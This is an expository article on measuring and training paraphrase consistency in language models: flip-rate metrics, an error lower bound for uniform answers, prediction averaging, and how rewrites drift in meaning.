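# Making a language model answer rephrased questions uniformly without losing accuracy

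## What does it mean for a model to answer the same question the same way?

A language model is a program that answers questions word by word, by computing which words are likely to follow the text so far. People ask for the same fact in many different wordings, and the model's answer can change with the wording. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) describes an example from MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. For the same chest X-ray, the model answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lung) and no to "Is pleural fluid present?" The margin, which is the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no", was 8.75 for the first wording, or odds of about 6,000 to 1 for yes. For the second it was −0.625, or odds of nearly 2 to 1 for no.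 The example comes from a collection of cases where rewording changed the model's answer, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Basic terms

A generator is a language model that writes an answer to a question, with or without retrieved documents. A paraphrase class is a set of wordings that count as the same question, so one answer should serve them all. In *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, Campese and Lauriola put two wordings in the same class if the people who ask them want the same information and could swap answers. For example, "How many calories in a cucumber?" and the search string "calories cucumber" meet this test. Researchers mostly use a model to write the paraphrases, and some fail the test, which somewhat inflates the figures below.

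Consistency is the degree to which a model's answers to the wordings in a class convey the same content, whether or not they are correct. Invariance is the strict form, in which every wording gets an identical answer. Accuracy is the share of answers that are factually correct, averaged over wordings. Unlike accuracy, consistency can be measured from the model's outputs alone, without a reference answer. This makes it easy to measure but also explains most of its weaknesses.

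Uniform answers matter for practical reasons. If two clinicians word the same question about a scan differently and get opposite answers, they can't rely on either. A model whose answers depend on wording also serves some users worse, because users differ in dialect and in how well they write the language. And testing a model on one wording gives its operator only weak evidence of how it will respond to the wordings customers use.

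### Separating wording from chance, and content from form

Language models usually pick each word at random from the likely candidates, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Researchers remove this effect with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word, or measure it by running the same prompt repeatedly. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compared this random variation with the variation caused by paraphrasing. For OpenAI's text-davinci-003, agreement was 82.1 out of 100 between answers to a single prompt at different levels of randomness, and 53.9 between answers to paraphrases. The answers to paraphrases were also sampled at random, so the lower figure includes some chance variation. Still, paraphrasing gave the lower agreement in all eight models tested.

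Two responses can also give the same answer in different words or formats. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return the results in JSON, a strict machine-readable format. They then reworded the instructions in three ways. Qwen2.5-7B kept the same category for 94 to 95% of items under every rewording, but the share of its outputs that contained valid JSON fell from 98.6% to about 31% under two of them. Chance does not explain the drop, because repeated runs of the original prompt kept the JSON intact for 98.4% of items. A program that compared raw outputs would record thousands of changes, but nearly all of them would be changes in format.

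### Counting disagreement

The flip rate is the share of cases in which rewording changes the answer. It can be measured per question, by counting questions with at least one flipped paraphrase, or per pair of original and paraphrase. If one of a question's four paraphrases gets a different answer from the original, the question rate for that question is 100% and the pair rate is 25%. If every question has k paraphrases and the pair rate is p, the question rate can be anywhere from p, when every paraphrase of each affected question flips, to k times p, when no question has more than one flip. With four paraphrases per question, a pair rate of 7% is therefore compatible with a question rate anywhere from 7% to 28%. The question rate also tends to rise as testers add paraphrases, because each one is another chance for the answer to change.

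Published rates for MedGemma-4B vary widely. In the training study that supplied the opening example, the rate is 0.16% of pairs on the standard question set and 14.6% on 158 yes/no questions. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a benchmark of 26,850 chest X-ray questions with 92,856 paraphrases, reports 6.7% for the same model on its Boston images and 18.2% on a subset about the presence of a finding. These rates differ in both questions and units, so they are hard to interpret unless both are given.

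Flip rates privilege one wording as the original. Mean pairwise agreement does not. For n answers a₁ to aₙ it is

agreement = 1/(n(n−1)) × the sum of s(aᵢ, aⱼ) over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j,

where s is 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they do not, or a score in between. Four yeses and one no give 12 agreeing pairs out of 20, so 0.6. That holds whichever wording drew the no, whereas the pair flip rate would be 25% if a paraphrase drew it and 100% if the original did. In practice the choice may matter little: Sadanandan and Behzadan computed a symmetric rate on 500 PSF-Med questions, found a correlation of 0.94 with the ordinary flip rate, and got the same ranking of models.

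### Who decides that two answers agree?

The pairwise formula goes back to Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who in 2021 published ParaRel, a dataset for testing whether models that fill in blanks supply the same word when a factual statement is paraphrased. Exact equality worked as s for single words, but it fails for sentences, so Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022) tested automatic replacements in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*. They correlated each replacement's scores with labels that three volunteers gave to 903 pairs of answers to paraphrased questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions.

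Word overlap did poorly, at 0.32, and overlap of named entities did worse, at 0.15. Such measures miss synonyms and score "there is fluid" and "there is no fluid" as nearly identical. Similarity between embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) reached 0.54. It can be high for answers on the same topic even when they contradict each other, and phrasing can still affect it. Campese and Lauriola, who rely on this measure, found that the largest Qwen3 model was more accurate than the next largest but scored lower on coherence, and they suspect that more varied phrasing was the cause. Entailment models, which classify whether one sentence follows from another, came closest to the volunteers, at 0.70. They have trouble with differences of detail, because "a small effusion on the left" implies "an effusion" but not the reverse.

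Most recent work uses another language model as a judge. The judge handles synonyms and odd formats, but it usually grades each answer against a reference instead of comparing the answers with each other. It then labels two different wrong answers "incorrect", and they count as agreement.

### Consistent, correct, both or neither

Consistency and accuracy combine in four ways. Suppose two users ask for the capital of Australia in different words:

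| | Same answer | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one right | Canberra, Canberra | Canberra, Sydney |
| None right | Sydney, Sydney | Sydney, Melbourne |

When a question has exactly one correct answer, a generator that answers every wording correctly is also consistent, with an agreement of 1. If it answers m of n wordings correctly, those m answers agree with each other, so agreement is at least m(m−1)/(n(n−1)). Nine correct answers out of ten therefore guarantee an agreement of at least 0.8. This reasoning fails for questions with several valid answers, since two correct answers may differ. High agreement does not guarantee any level of accuracy. A generator that gives the same wrong answer, such as "Sydney", to every wording has an agreement of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

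Real models can appear consistent because they rarely attempt an answer or don't use part of the input. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models under greedy decoding and graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama-3.1 8B received more than one grade within only 4.2% of paraphrase sets, against 29.7% for GPT-4.1. But Llama answered only 0.9% of the original questions correctly and, in a subset, declined to answer 95% of the time. Similarly, in PSF-Med, MedGemma-27B changed its answer to rephrased questions about the presence of a finding about half as often as MedGemma-4B (9.4% against 18.2%). Some of that stability probably comes from not using the X-ray, because the larger model gave the same answer to 85% of questions when the testers replaced the X-ray with a blank image,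 compared with 66% for the smaller model.

Whether consistency goes with accuracy depends on whether the comparison is among a single model's answers or between models. Raj and colleagues reported in 2022 that the two were uncorrelated among the answers of one small model, OPT-2.7B, where the volunteers' consistency labels correlated with accuracy at −0.10. Their 2023 paper again called the two independent. Campese and Lauriola compared eleven newer models and found a correlation of 0.64 in English and 0.39 over all six languages in the study, though eleven models are too few for a precise estimate. Better models can be more consistent overall even when consistency is a poor guide to which of a given model's answers are right.

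### How common flips are in models of 2025 and 2026

The largest of the recent studies of text-only models is that of Faghih and colleagues. They had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases, discarded near-copies, and kept those that passed two automatic checks of meaning; human annotators agreed with the checks on 92 to 98% of pairs. Average accuracy barely moved, typically by 0 to 5 percentage points. Single questions moved much more, as the results for GPT-4.1 show:

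| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, averaged over wordings | Paraphrase sets with more than one grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

The averages hold steady because the model gets some questions right in the original wording but wrong in a paraphrase, and about as many the other way around. In one case, Qwen 3 with 1.7 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, the majority grade over all wordings gave exactly the same accuracy as the original wording, although the two grades differed on 23% of questions.

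Larger models are more consistent. On GSM8K, the share of sets with more than one grade fell from 48% in the smallest Qwen 3 model to 16% in the largest. Letting the models reason at length before answering reduced instability further but did not eliminate it. GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 both date from spring 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better than those in the table.

There is less evidence on later models, and most of it is medical. Flip rates in PSF-Med range from 3% to 37% across nine models; its text defines the rate per question, but its results table labels it "per-paraphrase". GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 19.3% and 22.8% of the 500 questions that had caused the most flips across models, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary use. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), a study of four systems that read pathology slides, found that paraphrasing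 changed the answers to 8 to 23% of items, with no detectable change in accuracy for any system.

### Does rigid scoring create the flips?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to phrasing comes from how answers are scored. Many older tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answer options, or search its output for a set pattern, so a correct answer in an unexpected form counts as wrong. The researchers ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve versions of the instructions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation across versions of 0.28 under probability scoring and 0.005 when a language model judged the answers.

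Later work supports the point about probability scoring. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) rescored multiple-choice tests by giving each option the score of its highest-scoring paraphrase. This narrowed the gaps between English and Spanish results, even in open models of 70 to 120 billion parameters.

A small standard deviation in average accuracy doesn't show that flips are an artifact, because the average can stay steady while individual answers switch between right and wrong. Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of 50 questions per benchmark, and the answers were always right or always wrong across all twelve versions for only 73% of questions. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, where the standard deviation was only 0.005, the figure was 86%, so about one question in seven still flipped at least once. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 48%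 did.

Their templates reworded the instructions and the answer format, but not the question. Both teams tested GPT-4.1-mini, which allows a rough comparison. On SimpleQA, 12% of questions changed correctness across the instruction templates, while 18% of sets received more than one grade when Faghih and colleagues reworded the question. On competition mathematics, the templates produced the higher rate, 32% against 7.5% for the rewordings. The samples and the number of wordings differ, so we can't tell from this comparison which kind of rewording changes correctness more often, but both teams found flips without rigid scoring. In the opening example, the margin changed sign even though it is computed directly from the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", with no scoring of text.

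## When is one answer per question compatible with accuracy?

A model can give one answer per paraphrase class and still be right every time if all the wordings in each class have the same true answer. Otherwise, any single answer is wrong for some of the wordings. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, turned this observation into a lower bound on error. They studied image classifiers that have to give the same output for an image and its rotated or mirrored copies. Their proof requires only that the inputs fall into classes, so it also covers questions and their wordings.

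### The lowest error a uniform model can reach

Suppose the developers of a shop's customer service assistant put ten equally common wordings into one class. Seven ask how long customers have to return an item, and the true answer is 60 days. Three ask how long they have to return it for a full refund, and the true answer is 30 days, because after that the shop only gives store credit. If the assistant must give one answer to all ten, its best choice is "60 days", which is wrong for three of them, so the lowest possible error in this class is 30%. If 5% of all questions fall in classes like this one, and every other class has a single true answer, the lowest possible overall error is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, or 1.5%.

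To state this in general, let p(x) be the probability that a user sends wording x, f(x) the true answer to x, and h(x) the model's answer, which is the same for every wording in a class C. Wang and colleagues define the total dissent of a class as the probability of the wordings whose true answer differs from the most probable true answer in the class:

k(C) = the minimum, over all answers y, of the sum of p(x) over the wordings x in C with f(x) ≠ y.

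Their theorem is that

err(h) ≥ the sum of k(C) over all classes C.

The error of h is the total probability of the wordings it answers wrongly. Every wording belongs to exactly one class, so we can add up this probability class by class. Within a class C, h gives a single answer y, which is wrong for the wordings with f(x) ≠ y. Their total probability is at least k(C), because k(C) is the minimum of this probability over all possible y. Summing over the classes proves the bound.

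A model that gives each class its most probable true answer reaches the lower bound. When the true answer is the same throughout each class, every k(C) is zero, so the bound is zero too.

The bound depends on how often people use each wording, not on how many wordings there are. If the three refund wordings made up 80% of the traffic in their class, "30 days" would be the best common answer and the floor would be 20%. The most probable true answer may cover less than half of the class. With three true answers at 40%, 30% and 30%, the floor is 60%.

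The bound still holds if the model answers at random. If it draws its answer from the same distribution for every wording in a class, its expected error is a weighted average of the errors of fixed answers, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. A model that departs from the common answers on a share ε of traffic can reduce its error to at most ε below the bound.

Wang and colleagues show that when answers are numbers scored by squared error, the best common answer for a class is the mean of its true answers, and the lowest achievable average error is their variance. For the return question, the mean is 51 days, which is wrong for every customer.

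The effect of uniformity on accuracy is the difference between the uniform model's error and the error of the model it replaces, which is not the same as the floor. If the shop's current assistant is wrong on 40% of the questions in this class, always answering "60 days" would reduce the error to 30%.

### Tests of the bound

Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) had already proved a narrower version in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, for inputs that are equally likely within each class. If q is the share of a class that has the most common true answer, and c_q is the share of traffic in classes with that q, then accuracy is at most the sum of q × c_q. In the shop example this gives 1 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.985, so the minimum error is again 1.5 percentage points. The 2023 theorem includes this result as a special case but doesn't require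 inputs to be equally likely, which matters because some wordings of a question are far more common than others.

The 2022 paper tested its bound with pairs of images of three toy ducks. The second image showed the ducks rotated by one of eight angles, and the model had to name the angle. The researchers reversed the sign of the correct angle whenever the yellow duck stood to the left of the orange one. Their network gives the same output however the pair of images is turned, so it could not tell left from right. The sign makes no difference for 0° and 180°, which make up a quarter of the cases. For the other six angles, half of each class has one correct answer and half has its opposite, so the network can get at most half right. The highest possible accuracy is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%, and the measured accuracy matched it.

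Measured accuracy matched the calculated ceiling less closely for printed digits in the 2023 paper. A 9 turned upside down is a 6, so a network that ignores rotation should get at most half of the 6s and 9s right, for a ceiling of 90% across all ten digits. The rotation-ignoring network scored 92.5%, and an ordinary network without the constraint scored 96.6%. The score above the ceiling doesn't contradict the theorem. Wang and colleagues suspect that an upside-down 9 looks slightly different from a 6 in some fonts. The two would then not be in the same class, and the calculated ceiling would be too low.

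### What the bound takes for granted

The theorem assumes that wordings divide cleanly into classes, but a chain of small changes can lead from one question to a different one. "How long do I have to return this?" is close to "How long do I have to send this back?", which is close to "How long do I have to send this back and get my money?" A check that compares wordings two at a time may accept each step. If a model has to give the same answer to both wordings in each pair, it has to give one answer to the whole chain, even though the questions at the two ends have different true answers.

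The theorem also assumes that each wording has exactly one true answer. "When does the shop close?" has a different answer for each branch, so it has no single f(x) unless the branch counts as part of the question. If the input doesn't specify which branch the customer means, even a model that can answer each wording separately will make mistakes.

A further assumption is that the model can represent any assignment of answers to classes. The lower bound holds without this assumption, since a less expressive model can only do worse, but the claim that some uniform model reaches the bound depends on it.

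Beyond these assumptions, calculating the floor requires knowing how often people use each wording and what its true answer is. Wang and colleagues call the need for this knowledge the main limitation of their bounds. The developer of a deployed assistant could get the frequencies from logs of past questions, but someone would have to check the true answers for at least a sample of each class.

### A good uniform model can exist without training finding it

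When the truth is constant within every class, a table that lists the correct answer for each class is a uniform model with no errors. This proves that such a model exists, but doesn't show how to train one.

Developers usually train for uniformity through data augmentation, which means adding transformed copies of each example, such as paraphrases of a question, to the training data with the original label. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* that this produces an invariant model in simple linear cases but not in general. They trained one network on handwritten digits and another on pictures of clothes, both with copies rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. Each network learned to give similar outputs for rotated versions of the kind of image it had trained on. But as the digit network became more stable on rotated digits, it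 became less stable on rotated clothes, so it had not learned to ignore rotation in general. Similarly, a language model trained on paraphrases of medical questions could still answer paraphrased legal questions inconsistently, although this experiment used small image networks and can't show how likely that is.

Building the uniformity into the model doesn't guarantee success either. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (Kiani, Le and colleagues, 2024) studies how hard it is for gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, to learn functions that are known to be invariant. For several families of small networks, the number of steps needed grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the input, and in some cases exponentially. In many of these cases, knowing the invariance reduces the number of steps by a factor proportional to the number of transformations.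 For strings of n bits that keep their label when shifted in a circle, this reduces about 2ⁿ steps to about 2ⁿ/n, which is still too many for large n. These results concern specially constructed functions, the hardest in each family, so they don't show that paraphrase invariance is hard to learn in practice. They do show that, in general, training won't necessarily find the right answer just because that answer is constant.

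The constraint can also create spurious minima, which are points where training gets stuck although a better solution exists. *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025) proves this and reports that relaxing the constraint during training helps. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the choice of training algorithm can also affect which of the available solutions a network reaches.

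A robot experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023) shows how large the gap between the floor and the result can be. The robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The researchers constrained its policy to mirror the action whenever it received a mirrored image. They also made the two sides of the table different shades of grey, so a mirrored scene never occurred in the data. No two inputs in a class therefore conflicted, and the floor was zero. The constrained policy still succeeded in only 71.5% of trials, against 99.5% for an unconstrained one. It couldn't use the simple difference between left and right, and had to learn the pattern of grey shades instead.

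Such constraints can also help. In most versions of the duck experiment, where the rotated images likewise fell outside the data but no labels conflicted, the constrained network beat the ordinary one, especially with little training data. Developers can't tell from a floor of zero whether a constraint will help or hurt, so they have to measure its effect on the model they train.

### Averaging predictions over a class

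Developers can also make a model uniform after training by averaging its predictions over the class. For each possible answer, they average the probabilities the model assigns it across all wordings in the class, then use that average for every wording.

Whether averaging the model's probabilities across wordings helps depends on the measure of error. The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true answer, so it is zero when the model is certain and right, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If two equally common wordings have the same true answer, and the model gives it probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other, the losses are 0.11 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.20. After averaging, the probability is 0.5 for both wordings and the loss is 0.69.

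This improvement is an instance of Jensen's inequality. The function −ln is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, so a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below it. For probabilities pᵢ and weights wᵢ that add up to 1, it follows that

−ln(the sum of wᵢpᵢ) ≤ the sum of wᵢ × (−ln pᵢ).

The left side is the loss after averaging, and the right side is the mean loss before averaging. So averaging never raises the mean log loss when the true answer is the same across the class. Lyle and colleagues prove the same result for every convex loss.

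Averaging can increase the loss if either condition in this argument fails. One condition is that the true answer is the same for every wording. Suppose A is the true answer to one wording and B to the other, and the model gives the right answer probability 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1 each time. Averaging gives each answer 0.5 and raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.69. The other condition is that the weights match the share of users who choose each wording. Suppose both wordings have the same true answer, and the model gives it probability 0.9 for the wording that 99% of users choose and 0.1 for the wording that 1% choose. The mean loss is 0.13 before averaging, and weighting the two wordings equally raises it to 0.69.

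### Why lower log loss does not mean higher accuracy

Accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest probability. A small change in probability can switch that answer, and a large change can leave it as it was, so the error rate is not a convex function of the probabilities and Jensen's inequality doesn't apply. Suppose there are two possible answers, three equally common wordings, and the same true answer for all three:

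| Probability of the true answer | Log loss before | Log loss after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 67% | 0% |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 33% | 100% |

Averaging lowers the log loss in both rows, but in the top row it leaves all three wordings with the wrong answer, because one confident mistake outweighs two hesitant correct answers. In the bottom row, all three end up correct because one confident correct answer outweighs two hesitant mistakes. A majority vote, which ignores confidence, would give the opposite result in both rows.

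The log loss guarantees that the common answer is correct in one case, when the mean loss in a class is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). By Jensen's inequality, the averaged probability of the true answer is then above one half. Checking this condition requires knowing the true answer. The bottom row meets it, but the top row doesn't.

Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, found the same split between loss and accuracy when averaging the predictions of several models. They proved that adding predictions to the average never raises the expected loss if the loss is convex. Under some further conditions, adding predictions eventually lowers the error rate on inputs where the average converges to the right answer and raises it where the average converges to the wrong one. They illustrated this with a network that distinguishes melanomas from benign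 skin growths, averaging its predictions over runs with random parts of the network switched off. As they added runs, the log loss fell steadily, but overall accuracy showed no clear trend because it rose on the images that the full average classified correctly and fell on the others.

### How the conditions fail in practice

Developers rarely know exactly which questions are equivalent, so they often rely on similarity scores or another model's judgement. *Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be self-consistent. It calls for consistent answers only across rewordings that preserve the meaning, but this condition does not specify how to find those rewordings.

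A high similarity score doesn't show that two wordings should get the same answer. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested language models that grade other models' outputs, and reworded the grading instructions while keeping their similarity above 0.93. Agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), fell from 0.89 with a fixed prompt to 0.24 with the rewordings. The paper attributes this partly to the models' sensitivity to emphasis, register and implied meaning. Such cues are sometimes noise and sometimes evidence of what the user wants. The similarity score can't distinguish these cases, and the theorem gives a floor of zero only when the cues are noise.

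Even when all the wordings in a class ask the same question, their shared answer can be wrong, like "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. Suppose a model answers six of ten equally common wordings correctly. Making its answers uniform changes its accuracy in that class from 60% to either 100% or 0%. If a developer picks one of the ten answers at random and uses it for all ten wordings, the expected accuracy is still 60%. Uniformity therefore raises expected accuracy only if the method for choosing the answer picks a correct one more often than a random draw would.

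Many questions also have more than one true answer, but the theorem assumes that each has only one. Some methods make a similar assumption. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) trains a measure of whether two answers mean the same thing, and assumes that all correct answers to a query are equivalent in this sense. Under that assumption, 3 and 7 would count as the same answer to "Name a prime number below ten".

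A formal way to drop the assumption is to give each prompt a set of valid responses, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) does. A model then errs only when its answer is outside the set for that wording. The proof of the bound still works if k(C) is redefined as the minimum, over all answers y, of the total probability of the wordings for which y is not valid. The floor for a class is therefore zero whenever some answer is valid for every wording in it. For example, if a class consists of "Name a prime number below ten" and "Name an odd prime number below ten", the floor is zero because 3 is valid for both wordings, even though 2 is valid only for the first.

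## When is a rephrased question really a different question?

Researchers rarely have ready-made sets of paraphrases that all share the same true answer, so they ask a language model to rewrite each question and then try to remove rewrites that changed the meaning. A rewrite that changed the meaning can make a model look inconsistent in a test when it has correctly answered a different question, and in training it can teach the model a wrong answer.

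### How researchers build paraphrase classes

Faghih and colleagues used one of the more careful procedures. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each question either by following a random tip, such as reordering the clauses, or in a set tone, such as formal or casual. A program discarded rewrites that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the two questions asked the same thing, carried the same assumptions and allowed the same answer. Finally, an entailment model checked that each question followed from the other.

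Both checks of meaning have weaknesses. The same model wrote and judged the paraphrases, so whatever led it to change a question's meaning may also lead it to miss the change. Entailment is defined for statements, which can be true or false, and questions are neither. We can extend the definition to say that one question entails another if every full answer to the first also answers the second. For example, "Which city was she born in?" entails "Which country was she born in?", but not the reverse. An entailment model trained on statements may not follow this rule.

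Some researchers replace rejected rewrites instead of discarding them. *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) retries each rewrite until a language model accepts the result. Replacing rejects can increase the share of errors in the final set. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of faithful rewrites and 10% of drifted ones. If 10% of rewrites drift for an easy question and 90% for a hard one, about 1% of the accepted rewrites are wrong for the easy question and 49% for the hard one. If the researchers discard rejects, the hard question contributes few paraphrases, and about 10% of the combined set is wrong. If they replace rejects, both questions contribute equally, and the share rises to 25%.

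### Where the meaning slips

Changing a few words can change the scope of a question. "Is anything abnormal in the lungs?" and "Is anything abnormal on this X-ray?" have different answers if the lungs are clear but the heart is enlarged.

A rewrite can also lose a reference to time. In Campese and Lauriola's study, a model shortened "What month and year was 'Welcome to Paradise' first released?" to "'Welcome to Paradise' release date". The largest Qwen3 model answered October 4, 1994, which counted as wrong because the reference answer is December 1991. But Green Day recorded the song again for an album in 1994, so a date in that year is a reasonable answer once the word "first" is gone. Campese and Lauriola checked 300 English and Italian rewrites by hand and found that about 95% were equivalent to the originals. Recurring errors in Chinese and Japanese included lost details and rewrites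 that contained the answer. Including the answer makes a question too easy, even though the correct answer stays the same.

Other rewrites add a presupposition, as when "Is he taking the tablets?" becomes "Is he still taking the tablets?" If he never started, "no" is a good answer to the first question but a misleading one to the second, because it suggests that he used to take them.

Everyday terms can be broader than the technical terms they replace. Sadanandan and Behzadan treat "pneumothorax" and "collapsed lung" as equivalent, and say that a model that answers no to the first and yes to the second contradicts itself. A pneumothorax is air trapped around the lung. But doctors also use "collapse" when part of a lung deflates without air trapped around it, and for a patient with that condition, both answers could be right.

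Asking whether something is present also differs from asking whether it can be ruled out:

| What the X-ray shows | Is there fluid? | Can fluid be ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly fluid | Yes | No |
| Clearly no fluid | No | Yes |
| Unclear | Possibly | No |

A test that expects matching answers would count the correct answers in the first two rows as flips. Reversing one of the answers would not work for the third row. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore excluded such pairs from PSF-Med, and their judge rejected 93.3% of the rewrites that used negation.

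Sadanandan and Behzadan kept milder changes, such as turning "Is there X?" into "Is there any sign of X?" or "Can X be identified?" These flipped answers most often, at 25 to 35%, compared with 6 to 8% for swapped synonyms. They attribute the difference to the models' sensitivity to framing. But some of these flips may be justified, since a faint shadow can be a sign of fluid where there is none, and fluid can be present without being identifiable in the image.

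### The HotpotQA experiment

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) tried to measure the effect of drift. The paper introduces Con-RAG, a method that trains models to give consistent answers from retrieved documents. Llama-3.1-70B wrote two sets of paraphrases for HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require combining several facts. The prompt for one set included the correct answer and required every paraphrase to have exactly that answer, while the prompt for the other included the question but not the answer. Without the answer "American", the model changed a question about a person's nationality into one about their "ethnic background".

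The researchers then measured accuracy in three ways. Exact match requires the reference answer and nothing else, F1 gives partial credit for shared words, and relaxed match accepts any output that contains the reference answer.

| Questions | Exact match | F1 | Relaxed match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.0% | 44.1% | 42.0% |
| Paraphrased with the answer in view | 36.4% | 43.5% | 42.4% |
| Paraphrased without the answer | 27.4% | 36.1% | 35.4% |

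The paper takes the fall to 27.4% as a sign that many paraphrases had drifted. To see how much drift this would require, let d be the share of drifted paraphrases in the set written without the answer. Let a be the accuracy on the faithful ones, and b the accuracy on the drifted ones, scored against the original answer. Then

27.4 = (1 − d) × a + d × b.

If drift is the only cause, a is 36.4, the accuracy on paraphrases written with the answer in view. Then d must be about 25% if the model never gives the original answer to a drifted question (b = 0), and higher if b is higher.

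At the 5% error rate that Campese and Lauriola found in their sample, drift would explain at most 0.05 × 36.4 = 1.8 of the 9.0 points between the two sets. The true rate here may well be higher, because their rewrites came from larger models and mostly concerned single facts, whereas HotpotQA questions contain more details that a paraphrase can lose. Separating the effect of drift from that of model weakness would require labeling each paraphrase as faithful or drifted and measuring accuracy for each group.

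The two sets may also differ in difficulty. A writer that sees the answer "American" may keep the word "nationality" in the question, which indicates what form the answer should take. The researchers saw no paraphrase that leaked the answer, but a paraphrase can give a hint without containing the answer. The form of the answers probably explains some of the drop, since the gap between the two sets narrows from 9.0 points under exact match to 7.0 under relaxed match.

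Model weakness is easier to see in the paraphrases that were written by someone or something that could see the answer. Average accuracy hardly changed on them, but a language model judged only 62.5% of pairs of answers consistent. Some of that disagreement arose because different wordings retrieved different documents, but changes in the question's meaning probably explain little of it.

Showing the writer the answer works only when the answer is already known, as it is for benchmarks and labelled training data but usually not for new questions from users. If the reference answer is wrong, the writer may change the question to fit it. Con-RAG's prompt for questions with long answers leaves the answer out. The paper states that drift does not arise for these questions, but the HotpotQA experiment used short answers, so it can't confirm this.

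### Drift matters more when the model is strong

Faghih and colleagues repeated their test on GSM8K with a stricter filter, keeping a paraphrase only if GPT-5 also judged it equivalent. Agreement with human annotators rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%. The table gives the share of questions for which the grade in the original wording differed from the most common grade across wordings:

| Model tested | Original filter | GPT-5 must also agree |
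|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 17.7% | 18.8% |

They conclude that loose filtering doesn't explain the instability, which is clearly right for the two weaker models. But for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the stricter filter removed between a third and a half of the mismatches. That is only about a dozen questions per model, but it is to be expected, because a paraphrase that changes the question's meaning can produce a wrong grade however good the model is, and a strong model makes few other mistakes. As models improve, such paraphrases will probably account for a growing share of their measured inconsistency.

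### Varied paraphrases or faithful ones

A rewrite that barely changes the question is almost certain to keep its meaning, but it reveals little about the model. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on TruthfulQA in *Hallucination-R1*. They used DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether each paraphrase kept the original question's meaning, and a diversity score to measure how much the paraphrases of a question differed from each other.

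| Model writing the paraphrases | Judged faithful | Mean diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98.7% | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.4% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.0% | 0.89 |
| Hallucination-R1 | 87.5% | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.7% | 0.90 |

Qwen3-8B mostly produced near-copies of the original questions, while Qwen2.5-3B varied the wording but changed the meaning about a third of the time. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write better paraphrases and called the result Hallucination-R1. A paraphrase earned no reward if the judge found that it changed the meaning. Otherwise, the first stage of training rewarded variety, and the second also rewarded paraphrases that a model answered wrongly after answering the original question correctly. Training made the paraphrases both more faithful and more varied. But Qwen2.5-32B, without this training, wrote paraphrases that were even more faithful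 and almost as varied, so a more capable model can largely avoid the trade-off between faithfulness and variety.

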